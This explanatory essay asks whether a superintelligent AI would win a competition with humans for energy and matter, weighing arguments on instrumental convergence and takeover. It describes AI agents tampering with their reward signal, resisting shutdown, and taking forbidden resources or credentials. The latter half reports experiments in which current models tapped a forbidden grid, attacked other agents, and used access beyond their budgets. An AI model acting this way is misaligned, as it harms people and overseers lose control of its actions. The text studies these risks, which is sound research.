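# Resource competition between humans and superintelligent agents, and whether humans could win it

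## The argument and the terms it uses

Many researchers expect a superintelligent AI to be dangerous without expecting it to be malicious. One of their reasons is that energy and matter are limited, and an AI far more capable than people would want the energy and matter that people live on, and would get them. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student in engineering science at the University of Oxford, made this argument to the technology site Motherboard in September 2022. He said that in a world with infinite resources, "I would be extremely uncertain about what would ...", but that with finite resources there is "unavoidable competition", and nobody should expect to beat something "capable of outfoxing you at every turn" (quoted by Tangermann in *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will "Likely" Annihilate Humankind*).

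Cohen was explaining a paper with a narrower subject, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which considers an AI that learns its goal from a reward signal and ends up guarding the signal itself. The three thought catastrophe likely under certain assumptions, but granted that nearly all of these were contestable or avoidable. The interview leaves out the reward signal, so its version of the argument applies to any agent with a large enough demand for resources. Several headlines credited the work to Google DeepMind because the journal listed that affiliation for Marcus Hutter. Google said that DeepMind had no part in it and that Hutter had contributed under a university post. Cohen also asked for a correction, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*.

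Cohen's few sentences leave a good deal for the listener to fill in. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Usable resources are finite.
2. The agent can always use more of them.
3. What the agent wants includes what humans need.
4. A far more capable party wins a contest for those resources.
5. Nothing else, such as a need for humans, the cost of fighting them or care for their welfare, makes the agent hold back.

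If all five premises are true, humans should expect to lose what they need. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are close to Cohen's own words. For premise 2, Cohen added in the same interview that the agent would have "an insatiable appetite for more energy". Premise 3 comes from a Twitter thread quoted in *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"* (Felton, 2022). According to the thread, the agent can always put more energy to use, "but we need some energy to grow food".

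Premise 5 is unstated in the original, but the argument fails without it. A heavyweight boxer on a commuter train could take almost any other passenger's lunch. The supply of food is limited, the boxer may be hungry, and the other passengers need to eat. But the boxer won't take it, because there are police at the next station, the boxer probably has a conscience, and a boxer who wants lunch tomorrow has a reason not to rob the person who makes it. A superintelligent agent might lack all of these reasons, but that needs a separate argument, because its ability to win does not show that it lacks them.

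*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is a more recent restatement with the same gap. It claims that a rational AI will choose the least-cost means of getting resources, and that a superintelligent one will take what it wants from humans. The second claim follows from the first only if taking costs less than buying, which depends on how humans can respond and what they have to sell.

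The argument also assumes that the agent already exists and has the wrong goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a longer argument, which Thorstad (2026) lays out in six steps in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: (1) by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) building aligned agents is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned agents seek power over humans; (5) this power-seeking grows until humanity as a whole is disempowered; and (6) that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Competition for resources is one way power-seeking could lead to disempowerment. Someone who rejects one of Carlsmith's first three steps can still accept all five premises above as a description of an agent that nobody will build.

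### Resources, agents and goals

A *resource* is anything an agent can use up or occupy to reach its goals, such as energy, matter, land, computing hardware, or time. A resource is *rival* when one party's use of it prevents another party from using it. For example, a kilowatt-hour that runs a server cannot also run an irrigation pump. A mathematical proof is not rival, because any number of people and machines can use it at once without using it up. Humans and an AI can compete only over rival resources, so premise 3 amounts to the claim that the agent wants some of the same rival resources that humans need.

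A *superintelligent agent*, or superintelligence, is an AI that pursues goals and is far better than the best humans at nearly all tasks, including planning and strategy. A system that answers questions brilliantly but pursues no goals would have no reason to compete with humans for resources such as farmland. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which doesn't imply wisdom or good judgement about which ends are worth having. Similarly, an AI "wants" energy if it seeks energy to serve its goals, and it need not feel anything about it. Bostrom points out that people file tax returns without any craving to do so, because filing spares them trouble that would get in the way of other things.

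An *insatiable goal* is one that an agent can always advance a little further with more resources, whereas extra resources eventually stop helping with a satiable goal. The standard example of an insatiable goal is making as many paperclips as possible, since every extra tonne of steel means more paperclips.

Insatiable goals differ in how much an agent can gain by pursuing them further, and this affects premise 5. Suppose each unit of resource adds the same amount, k, to the agent's goal, and the agent also cares a little about people, so it counts dispossessing them as a loss of c. If humans hold R units, the agent does better by taking them whenever kR is greater than c. However large c is, this will be true if R is large enough. Now suppose an agent wants to make some event as probable as it can and has already reached 99%. This agent is also insatiable, because it can always use more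 energy to get to 99.9% and then to 99.99%, but all its remaining gains add up to at most one percentage point. If it counts dispossessing humans as worse than losing that point, it leaves them alone.

An agent is *misaligned* when its goals differ from what humans want, though definitions vary. Some authors apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, while Carlsmith applies it to unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. On most of these definitions, a system can easily be misaligned, and the misalignment can be trivial. Thorstad imagines a system that puts slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea, which would be misaligned but no cause for concern.

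The resource argument requires much stronger misalignment, and Thorstad offers two candidates. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent sees far less wrong with disempowering humans than it should. In "rapid swamping", the agent may see disempowering humans as very wrong, but it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success outweighs the harm. This is the case above where kR exceeds c. Thorstad doubts that evidence from present systems points to misalignment on that scale. The known examples are about as serious as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests.

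### What would count as losing

"Humans lose" can describe very different futures. Suppose people use 100 units of energy a year when the agent arrives, and the agent builds enough power stations to raise the total to 10,000.

| Outcome | In the example |
|---|---|
| Humans keep control of resources | People decide how all 10,000 units are used, including the agent's own supply |
| Humans keep as much as they had before AI | The agent controls 9,900 units and people go on using 100 |
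| Humans survive on what is left to them | People get 5 units, enough to feed a much smaller population |
| Humans do not survive | People get nothing, or too little to grow food |

In the second row, the human share falls from 100 percent to one percent. Humans have lost badly if winning means controlling the world, but households would notice no difference in their heating or food.

Cohen is referring to the outcome in the bottom row. Felton quotes Cohen describing a competition over "the last bit of available energy", in which "losing would be fatal". Cohen and Hutter similarly call such an agent probably incompatible with humanity's continued survival in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. This outcome requires the strongest premises. Humans would lose control if the agent wanted a large share and could get it, but they would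 die out only if it wanted even the last few units and had no reason to leave them alone.

### Where the argument came from

The idea of a machine seizing resources to pursue its goal is older than the theory that explains it. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, is supposed to have suggested that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. The attribution is second-hand, and *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, qualifies it with "possibly". Minsky (1984) did write, in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, that once programs can make themselves more powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" could put their goals ahead of ours, but that passage doesn't mention resources. *The Basic AI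 Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and that acquiring resources is one. Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk given in March 2008, gives the example of a chess robot that, unless designed very carefully, will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal. It will seek space, time, free energy and matter because having more of them helps with nearly every goal, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. That last point covers the part of premise 5 about care, but not the parts about need and cost.

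Bostrom turned this into two general theses in 2012, and the book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought them to a much wider readership. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, not how hard any particular combination would be to build. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Together, the theses imply that even an agent that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi will often have reason to acquire matter and energy without limit, and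 to remove anything that threatens it. Bostrom's claims about unlimited acquisition mainly concern an agent with no serious rivals; where there may be others of similar power, strategic considerations complicate matters "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Bostrom also allowed that the pi-calculator might treat people well for as long as that was the best way to get more digits, but would stop once it expected more digits from destroying them. This raised the question behind premise 5 ten years before Cohen's interview.

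The weak point in the convergence thesis is the step from saying that resources would help agents to saying that agents will pursue them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduced the resource drive to advice: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, try to get more resources. This is hard to fault for an agent that cares only about chess, but Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals. Money would help most of us with many of our goals, yet most of us would not rob a bank even if we were sure of getting away with it, because we also value other people's welfare and the rule of law. Thorstad therefore separates three claims: that resources and power would help with many goals, that many agents will in fact pursue them, and that many agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's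 argument and the bottom row of the table both depend on the third and strongest claim, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not establish it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic, finding some truth in the idea that power is useful whatever one's goals. But Tarsney thinks the idea may not predict much, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that satisfies premise 4 is in roughly that position, so Tarsney's doubt is weakest in the case Cohen describes. This does not weaken Thorstad's doubt, since the bank robber in that example was already certain to get away with it.

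## Why a capable agent would want more than it needs

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible satisfies premise 2 by definition, but nobody has much reason to build one. The premise therefore needs support from goals that a developer might plausibly choose. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose goal looks as if it could be fully satisfied, because its score can never go above 1. They argue that it would still want all the energy it could get.

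### The box and the camera

Their paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and learns which actions bring more of it. In its thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is on a scale from 0 to 1. The designers point a camera at the box, and software reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as its reward. Real designers have no such box, but assuming they do rules out blaming what follows on their having measured the wrong thing.

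After a while, the agent has a long record of rewards that fits two hypotheses equally well. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. (Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.) An agent with a long future ahead of it has good reason to find out which is right, because the best behaviour depends on the answer. It can easily test this by slipping a sheet of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera while the box shows 0.4. A reward of 1 arrives, so the box hypothesis is false, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera records. The test was bound to give this result, because reward reaches the agent only through the camera.

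The problem doesn't depend on the magic box. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets its reward when its camera detects a smile, and that glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. It is also hard to tell the agent that such rewards don't count. If the designers press a button whenever a reward is spurious, the agent can still hypothesize that its reward equals what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thought that adding many such complications might make the agent dismiss the camera hypothesis from the start, and hoped someone would investigate.

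The agent needs only a piece of paper and a working camera, which take almost no energy, but it wants more energy to protect them. The Conversation lists asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the things that might damage the camera, and more energy can always provide a little more protection. Since the reward cannot exceed 1, the agent can improve only its chance of receiving it. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the agent will take any action that raises its chance of full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The agent's goal does not penalize using energy, which people feel is bad in itself.

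The podcast's hosts suggested that it would be easier for the agent to rewrite its own code so that the reward always reads 1. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch the machine off the next day, so the agent would still need the fortress.

The agent always has a reason to take more, but a little care for people can outweigh most of these reasons, since the gain in Cohen's example is only nine ten-millionths of the maximum reward. It has a much stronger reason to stop people who could switch it off. If they have an even chance of succeeding, removing that threat is worth half of everything the agent cares about. The argument therefore supports the outcome where humans lose control better than the one where they go extinct, because the agent gains far more from taking control than from taking the last of their energy.

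### Six assumptions

The paper sets out six assumptions behind this reasoning. Critics could dispute some of them, and agents that Cohen has described or designed may be counterexamples to the rest.

| Assumption, in plain words | Where it is in dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person | **Critics reject** the picture behind it, in which a trained agent pursues reward |
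| 2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the answer | Fails for a cautious agent that Cohen designed |
| 3. The agent has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis | Fails for narrow agents, such as chess programs |
| 4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little | Fails for agents that care only about the near future |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Doubtful for an agent under tight physical confinement |
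| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any winnable game | This is close to premise 4, and just as open to dispute |

Assumptions 3 and 4 show which agents avoid this problem. A program that has only ever played chess would never test the idea that "I am on a planet where a computer is simulating a chess game, and reward comes from that computer's memory", because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler. An agent that values only its next five rewards is safe for a different reason. If it gives up one reward to run a test, it loses a fifth of everything it values, while an agent with a million rewards ahead of it loses only a millionth. Developers could therefore avoid the problem by building short-sighted agents, but they may not want to, since long projects are among the most valuable things an agent could do.

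The dispute over assumption 1 is more fundamental, because it concerns whether the agent wants reward at all. *Reward is not the optimization target*, by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning do not, in general, optimise reward. Turner later restricted the essay to one family of training methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly and give it no explicit model of its environment. One of Cohen's interviewers explained the idea with dogs. A trainer who rewards a trick with treats may end up with a dog that wants treats. A breeder who picks the best performer from each litter also gets dogs that do the trick, but those dogs may know nothing about treats. If training works more like breeding, the finished agent has no particular reason to fortify a camera.

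Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, each fifty times. To do well, it must use the score to find out what it is supposed to do. Cohen argues that any agent that treats an observation as evidence about its goal can gain by interfering with that observation. A contribution to *When is reward ever the optimization target* adds that Turner's claim fails even for the methods it was restricted to, because training can produce a system that keeps learning as it works.

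These replies show that a versatile agent must sometimes pay attention to its score, but not that it would value the score above everything else. People playing an unfamiliar arcade game also work out what raises the score, but few make it their main goal in life. If Turner is right, a trained agent has some other goal, and how much it wants resources depends on that goal. So a better defence of premise 2 would work for many different goals.

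### Cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, set out to provide one, turning Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal claims into theorems. Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and picks an action for each one. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action changes the state of its region, and may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility, which measures how well its goal is served, depends on the final states and is a sum over the regions:

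U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent chooses the feasible strategy that makes U largest. It is *indifferent* to a region if that region's term in U is the same whatever happens there.

A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources the agent put in and produces some new ones. The paper's example is building solar panels, which takes energy that the panels later give back. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy if it borrows only resources that the strategy isn't using in other regions.

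The first two theorems assume the agent is indifferent to a region. Under the first, if a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of the agent's best strategies, then at least one best strategy takes resources from the region, so the agent might take them. The second gives a condition under which it will. Let u be the highest utility the agent could reach using nothing from the region. If a compatible cheap lunch would supply the resources for a strategy worth more than u, then every best strategy takes resources from the region. A third theorem extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If the region's contribution to the agent's utility can vary by at most Δ, every best strategy still takes resources from the region whenever the cheap lunch would support a strategy worth more than u + Δ.

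Suppose there are three regions: a factory, a desert and a valley where people live. An agent values only paperclips in the factory, and each clip takes one unit of energy. It starts with 10 units and a digger that can strip a region of energy without wearing out. The desert holds 20 units and the valley holds 5.

The agent can make 30 clips without touching the valley, so u = 30. Once the digger has stripped the desert, it is idle, so the agent loses nothing by sending it to the valley. That brings in 5 more units, for a total of 35 clips, so every best strategy strips the valley. The agent has nothing against the people there, and the desert holds four times as much energy, but neither fact protects them because the agent can take the energy from both places.

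Small changes to the example show what the result depends on:

- **Some care for the valley.** If an intact valley is worth 3 clips to the agent, sparing it gives 33 and stripping it gives 35, so the agent strips it. If an intact valley is worth 8 clips, sparing it gives 38 and the people are safe.
- **Costly taking.** If the digger breaks after one trip, stripping the valley is no longer a cheap lunch. The agent sends the digger to the desert and leaves the valley alone. The same would be true if the people in the valley could wreck the digger before it took anything.
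- **A goal that stops.** If the agent wants 25 clips and no more, the desert is enough. The second theorem no longer applies. The first still does, so some best strategies strip the valley and others spare it, and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

The last change matters most for premise 2. The second theorem assumes that an agent's goal gains from more resources, and the theorems do not show that this is always true. Someone who doubts premise 2 can therefore accept all the mathematics. Cohen's point about probability fills part of the gap. The model leaves out chance, but a real agent can never be quite certain that its 25 clips exist and will continue to exist. If it wants to be as certain as possible, the valley's 5 units are useful again.

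The paper's example is the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X (disordered). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X, or it can spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives no weight to the region where humans live, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, every best strategy burns all the bits there, or all but one.

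Even if the agent gives the human region some weight, it turns the region's bits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. People who had arranged their bits in a pattern they liked would lose the pattern either way. This corrects the valley example, where caring about the valley meant caring about it as it was.

 An agent can care about a place and still want it to be quite different from what its inhabitants want.

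Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge their model's limits. It divides the universe into regions with sharp borders, which real regions lack. The agent stands outside its universe, so the model handles self-preservation clumsily, and it treats other agents as predictable parts of the environment. It also assumes an agent that always finds the best strategy, which would require near-omniscience. The theorems therefore show what such an agent would do, but not when a real, limited system would start to do the same. They also rely on the substantial condition that the agent can take resources without using up more than it gains. The paper defends this condition by pointing to how much energy the Earth's surface offers and how easily humans have profited from it, but humans did not have to take it from anyone who could plan a defence.

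### Goals drawn at random

Another way to support premise 2 is to ask what agents would do if their goals were drawn at random. If most of them gathered resources, we might expect the same of an agent whose goals we don't know. The best-known theorem of this type is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner and four colleagues. It shows roughly that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among the states an agent could reach, the agent does best by keeping more options open. Suppose an agent could end up in any of eight states, one of which is being switched off. If a shuffle is equally likely to put the highest reward on any of the eight, the agent does better to stay on seven times out of eight. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that care about the distant future would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

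Thorstad has three objections. The first is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and it is conjecture that agents would also gather resources, or gather enough to ruin humanity. The second uses an imaginary place called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents would rather go there than anywhere else. Either this is true and gives us an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

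Thorstad's last and most important objection is that a trained agent's goals come from its training, so counting the goals it might have had is little help in predicting which ones training will produce. Suppose a person can help an old lady across the road or rob her, and values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to rearrange the values so that a crime ranks highest, but it doesn't make crime any more likely.

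This objection applies to every result about random goals. It removes a reason to expect dangerous goals but doesn't give us a reason to expect safe ones. To argue for safe goals, Thorstad relies partly on the moral understanding of language models. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of how a model would behave during a long task when nobody has raised the moral question.

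Tarsney asks which claims about power can be proved from very little. Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility, and the process that generates its goals favours no outcome over any other. Power is the ability to bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Two of the results bear directly on resources:

- If one option makes available every lottery that another does, and some more besides, a random agent is more likely to choose the wider option, though it may not.
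- If the wider option extends the range in every direction, so that the agent could do better whatever it wanted, then it is practically certain to choose it. It would even accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there, provided the risk was small enough.

Money, energy and computing power might give an agent more options without closing any off, though Tarsney says that treating them this way is a considerable idealisation. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases the results may not show which option an agent would prefer.

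Tarsney proves that no measure of power can fill this gap for all random agents. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome but one gets what it wants with certainty under A and with probability 5/6 under B. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/3 chance under A and a 1/2 chance under B. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals, which we assumed we didn't know.

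Even where more power is clearly better for the agent, gaining it need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Power becomes at least partly rival when agents want different things and won't give way. A theorem about seeking power therefore supports premise 2 only when that power consists of rival resources.

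The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that an agent with random desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires, and having more choices later. In an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow states outright that we should not give better than even odds that such an agent would choose to acquire resources.

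Gallow and Tarsney are mostly answering different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Tarsney's strongest result assumes that the agent can gain extra resources without closing off anything it might want. Gallow asks about acquiring resources in general, which often does close things off. The answer also depends on whether we count whole plans or the steps they share. Suppose an agent has a hundred possible plans, each equally likely to be its favourite, and 99 of them begin with building a power station. The agent will almost certainly build the power station, even though no single plan has an advantage over any other. Whether real choices look like this depends on how many goals a power station would serve, and we can't learn that by assuming the agent's desires are random.

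### Could an agent have enough?

The results so far don't rule out an agent that takes what it needs and stops. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked, argues that we shouldn't count on one. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives several reasons.

The simplest reason to expect a capable agent to want more than it needs is commercial. Suppose OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody. The company would regard this as a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on. Some people retire after making a million dollars, but others still become billionaires. Likewise, one easygoing AI wouldn't prevent someone from building a more ambitious one, which on this view is the one that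 matters.

Yudkowsky also argues that training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious. One example is Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without feeling anything about it. A version that let its opponent have a pawn or two would be no simpler to build, and developers have little reason to want one. This is a good argument that profitable AIs will work hard. But Stockfish works extremely hard at a limited task, and it seeks nothing further when the game is over. A company could make a great deal of money from an AI that pursued each task tenaciously and then stopped, so commercial pressure to build hard-working AIs doesn't necessarily favor AIs with insatiable goals.

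An agent that *satisfices*, accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best, might still take more than it needs. Yudkowsky points out that such an agent might build a successor that doesn't satisfice, because that plan would also be good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the same warning. Suppose an agent will accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a cup of coffee. Walking to the kitchen gives 97%, and building a second agent that seizes the national grid to protect the coffee machine gives 99.99%. Both plans meet the threshold, and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the first.

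But nothing in the satisficing rule favours building a maximiser either, so the argument shows only that a satisficer might build one. Whether it would depends largely on how it chooses among plans that are good enough. If it prefers the plan that takes the least effort, it will make coffee itself, because that is easier than designing a new mind. But for a task like curing cancer, building a maximiser to do the work could well take the least effort. So satisficing looks least safe on hard tasks, which are the ones people want a superintelligence for.

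Yudkowsky's remaining argument is about what training is likely to produce. If an AI ends up with a hundred different wants, probably at least one of them can always be satisfied a little better with more energy. That one want makes the AI insatiable overall, even if the other 99 can be fully satisfied. This is plausible for goals that nobody chose carefully. But as with the camera, the insatiable want may be so weak that a modest amount of care for people would outweigh it. If the agent has no such care and can take more with little effort, even a very weak want is enough to make it do so.

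For an agent's goal to remain satiable, every part of it would have to reach a point where more resources no longer help. The agent would also have to settle for being sure enough that it had met the goal, since an agent that wants to be as sure as possible always has a use for more resources. And it would have to count the resources used by its successors and helpers as its own, or it could limit its own use while they kept taking more.

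An agent with a satiable goal would also have to keep that goal to remain content with a little. Bostrom argues that agents have reason to preserve their goals, and such an agent has no obvious reason to make itself want more. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could drift from a satiable goal to an insatiable one without ever being irrational, though it could also drift the other way.

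Finally, everyone else would have to be prevented from building an insatiable agent, or somebody would have to be able to stop it. Yudkowsky proposes an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere. Satiable agents might instead stop an insatiable newcomer if it threatened what they had, but to be sure of stopping it they might need far more resources than they would otherwise want.

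## What present AI agents do when resources are scarce

The arguments so far concern agents that nobody has built, but researchers have put language models in control of simpler agents that run short of food, power, money or computing time. These agents are poor substitutes for a superintelligence, but experiments with them can show whether an agent stops taking resources once it has enough. According to Premise 2, it won't. Heavy use during a shortage is less informative, because an agent with a modest goal that can be fully met would also take a lot then.

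### Agents that need power to survive

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested some agents that started with more power than they needed. Four copies of a language model play a game lasting 13 turns, and each copy loses one unit of power per turn. An agent needs about 12.5 units to reach the end. It can draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery or take 10 from a city grid, which the prompt forbids because the grid powers hospitals and homes. Mohammadi and Yavari ran eleven models ten times each at three levels of starting power, and variations on the prompt brought the total to 570 runs. At the highest level, each agent starts with 30 units.

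| Model | Grid taps per run, starting with 30 units each | Grid taps per run, starting with 10 units each | Agents alive at the end, starting with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |

The three models that misused the grid most did so more often when resources were scarce, but they still tapped it 20 to 27 times a run when they had no need to. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped it, although more than half its agents died in the scarce version. All four agents could have survived by drawing 2.5 units each from the battery.

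The experiment also has a "greed index", the power a group acquired divided by the 50 units it needed to survive. o4-mini's index was 5.92 in the version where groups started with plenty of power. Together with the tap counts, the indices imply that ten of the eleven models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, emptied the shared battery in that version too. The exception, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, took about 21 of the battery's 30 units. So the models differed greatly in their willingness to harm people, but nearly all took everything they could get without harming anyone outside the game.

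This is the best evidence for premise 2 in any of these experiments. But the motive came from each agent's prompt, which included the words "primary goal is to survive by maintaining your personal power". Some agents also misjudged how much they needed. One Gemini agent with nine turns left called 16 units "dangerously low". The behaviour also depended on the prompt's wording. When Mohammadi and Yavari added lines saying that tapping the grid brings guilt and sharing power brings satisfaction, taps per run with plentiful resources fell from 24.7 to 2.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 19.7 to 1.8 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Under scarcity, the same lines reduced Qwen's taps only from 31.3 to 20.8.

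In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents no survival goal in the prompt. The agents live on a grid, spend energy on every step, and die when their energy runs out. In the harshest test, two agents stand side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere, and either can kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

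Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They suggest that GPT-4o's aggression without the sentence may reflect a genuine survival instinct. But GPT-4o might have been playing a role both times, first as a desperate survivor and then as a cooperative player. There may also have been only six trials per condition, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one.

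In a version with plenty of food, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they were rich in energy and the population had reached its cap, while GPT-4o agents kept roaming. Roaming isn't the same as hoarding, since a step uses twice as much energy as staying put, but the GPT-4.1-mini agents do seem to have stopped seeking more energy.

### Taking what nobody offered

Both of those experiments gave agents their own energy supply. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used ordinary office work instead. It tested agents on seven computer tasks, each with an approved route and a shortcut that the rules usually forbid. In one task, a cloud service is about to run out of credits, and the agent can ask for more or take another team's. In another, the agent can run a job under an account with a bigger quota. Across ten models, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680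 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

The rate depended mostly on whether the agent needed the shortcut. With the approved route open, agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs, and with it blocked, in 37 of 210. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. In another pair of conditions the rules allowed the shortcut. Agents then used it about 8% of the time when it helped with the task, and about 0.5% of the time when it didn't. An agent with an open-ended appetite for credits would have had some reason to take them anyway, since they might come in handy later. (These rates pool the tasks about resources with others about avoiding shutdown, so they are only a rough guide to appetite.)

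In one run, the approved route left the cloud service 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 broke the rules by moving 500 credits from another team, which was no more than the task required, and said that finance would reconcile the transfer later. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In *RSIGym* (2026), Claude Opus 5 found credentials that let it send requests to other models outside its budget. It had spent about six cents when the experimenters ended the run, so it's harder to say where it would have stopped.

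Agents also misuse budgets that are theirs to spend, sometimes by spending too much and sometimes by stopping too early. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading agents kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed, because they were too optimistic. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents declared the work finished before their budget ran out in 39 of 60 runs. One handed in a partial file with nearly 4.95 million tokens left (tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write). Neither mistake suggests a wish for more resources, since the first comes from overconfidence and an agent that always had a use for more would not leave most of its budget unspent.

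### Sharing a limited stock

AI agents that share a renewable resource often exhaust it. The best-known demonstration is GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which groups of agents share resources such as a fishery or a pasture. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models in GovSim sustained the resource, and most of the failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of overuse.

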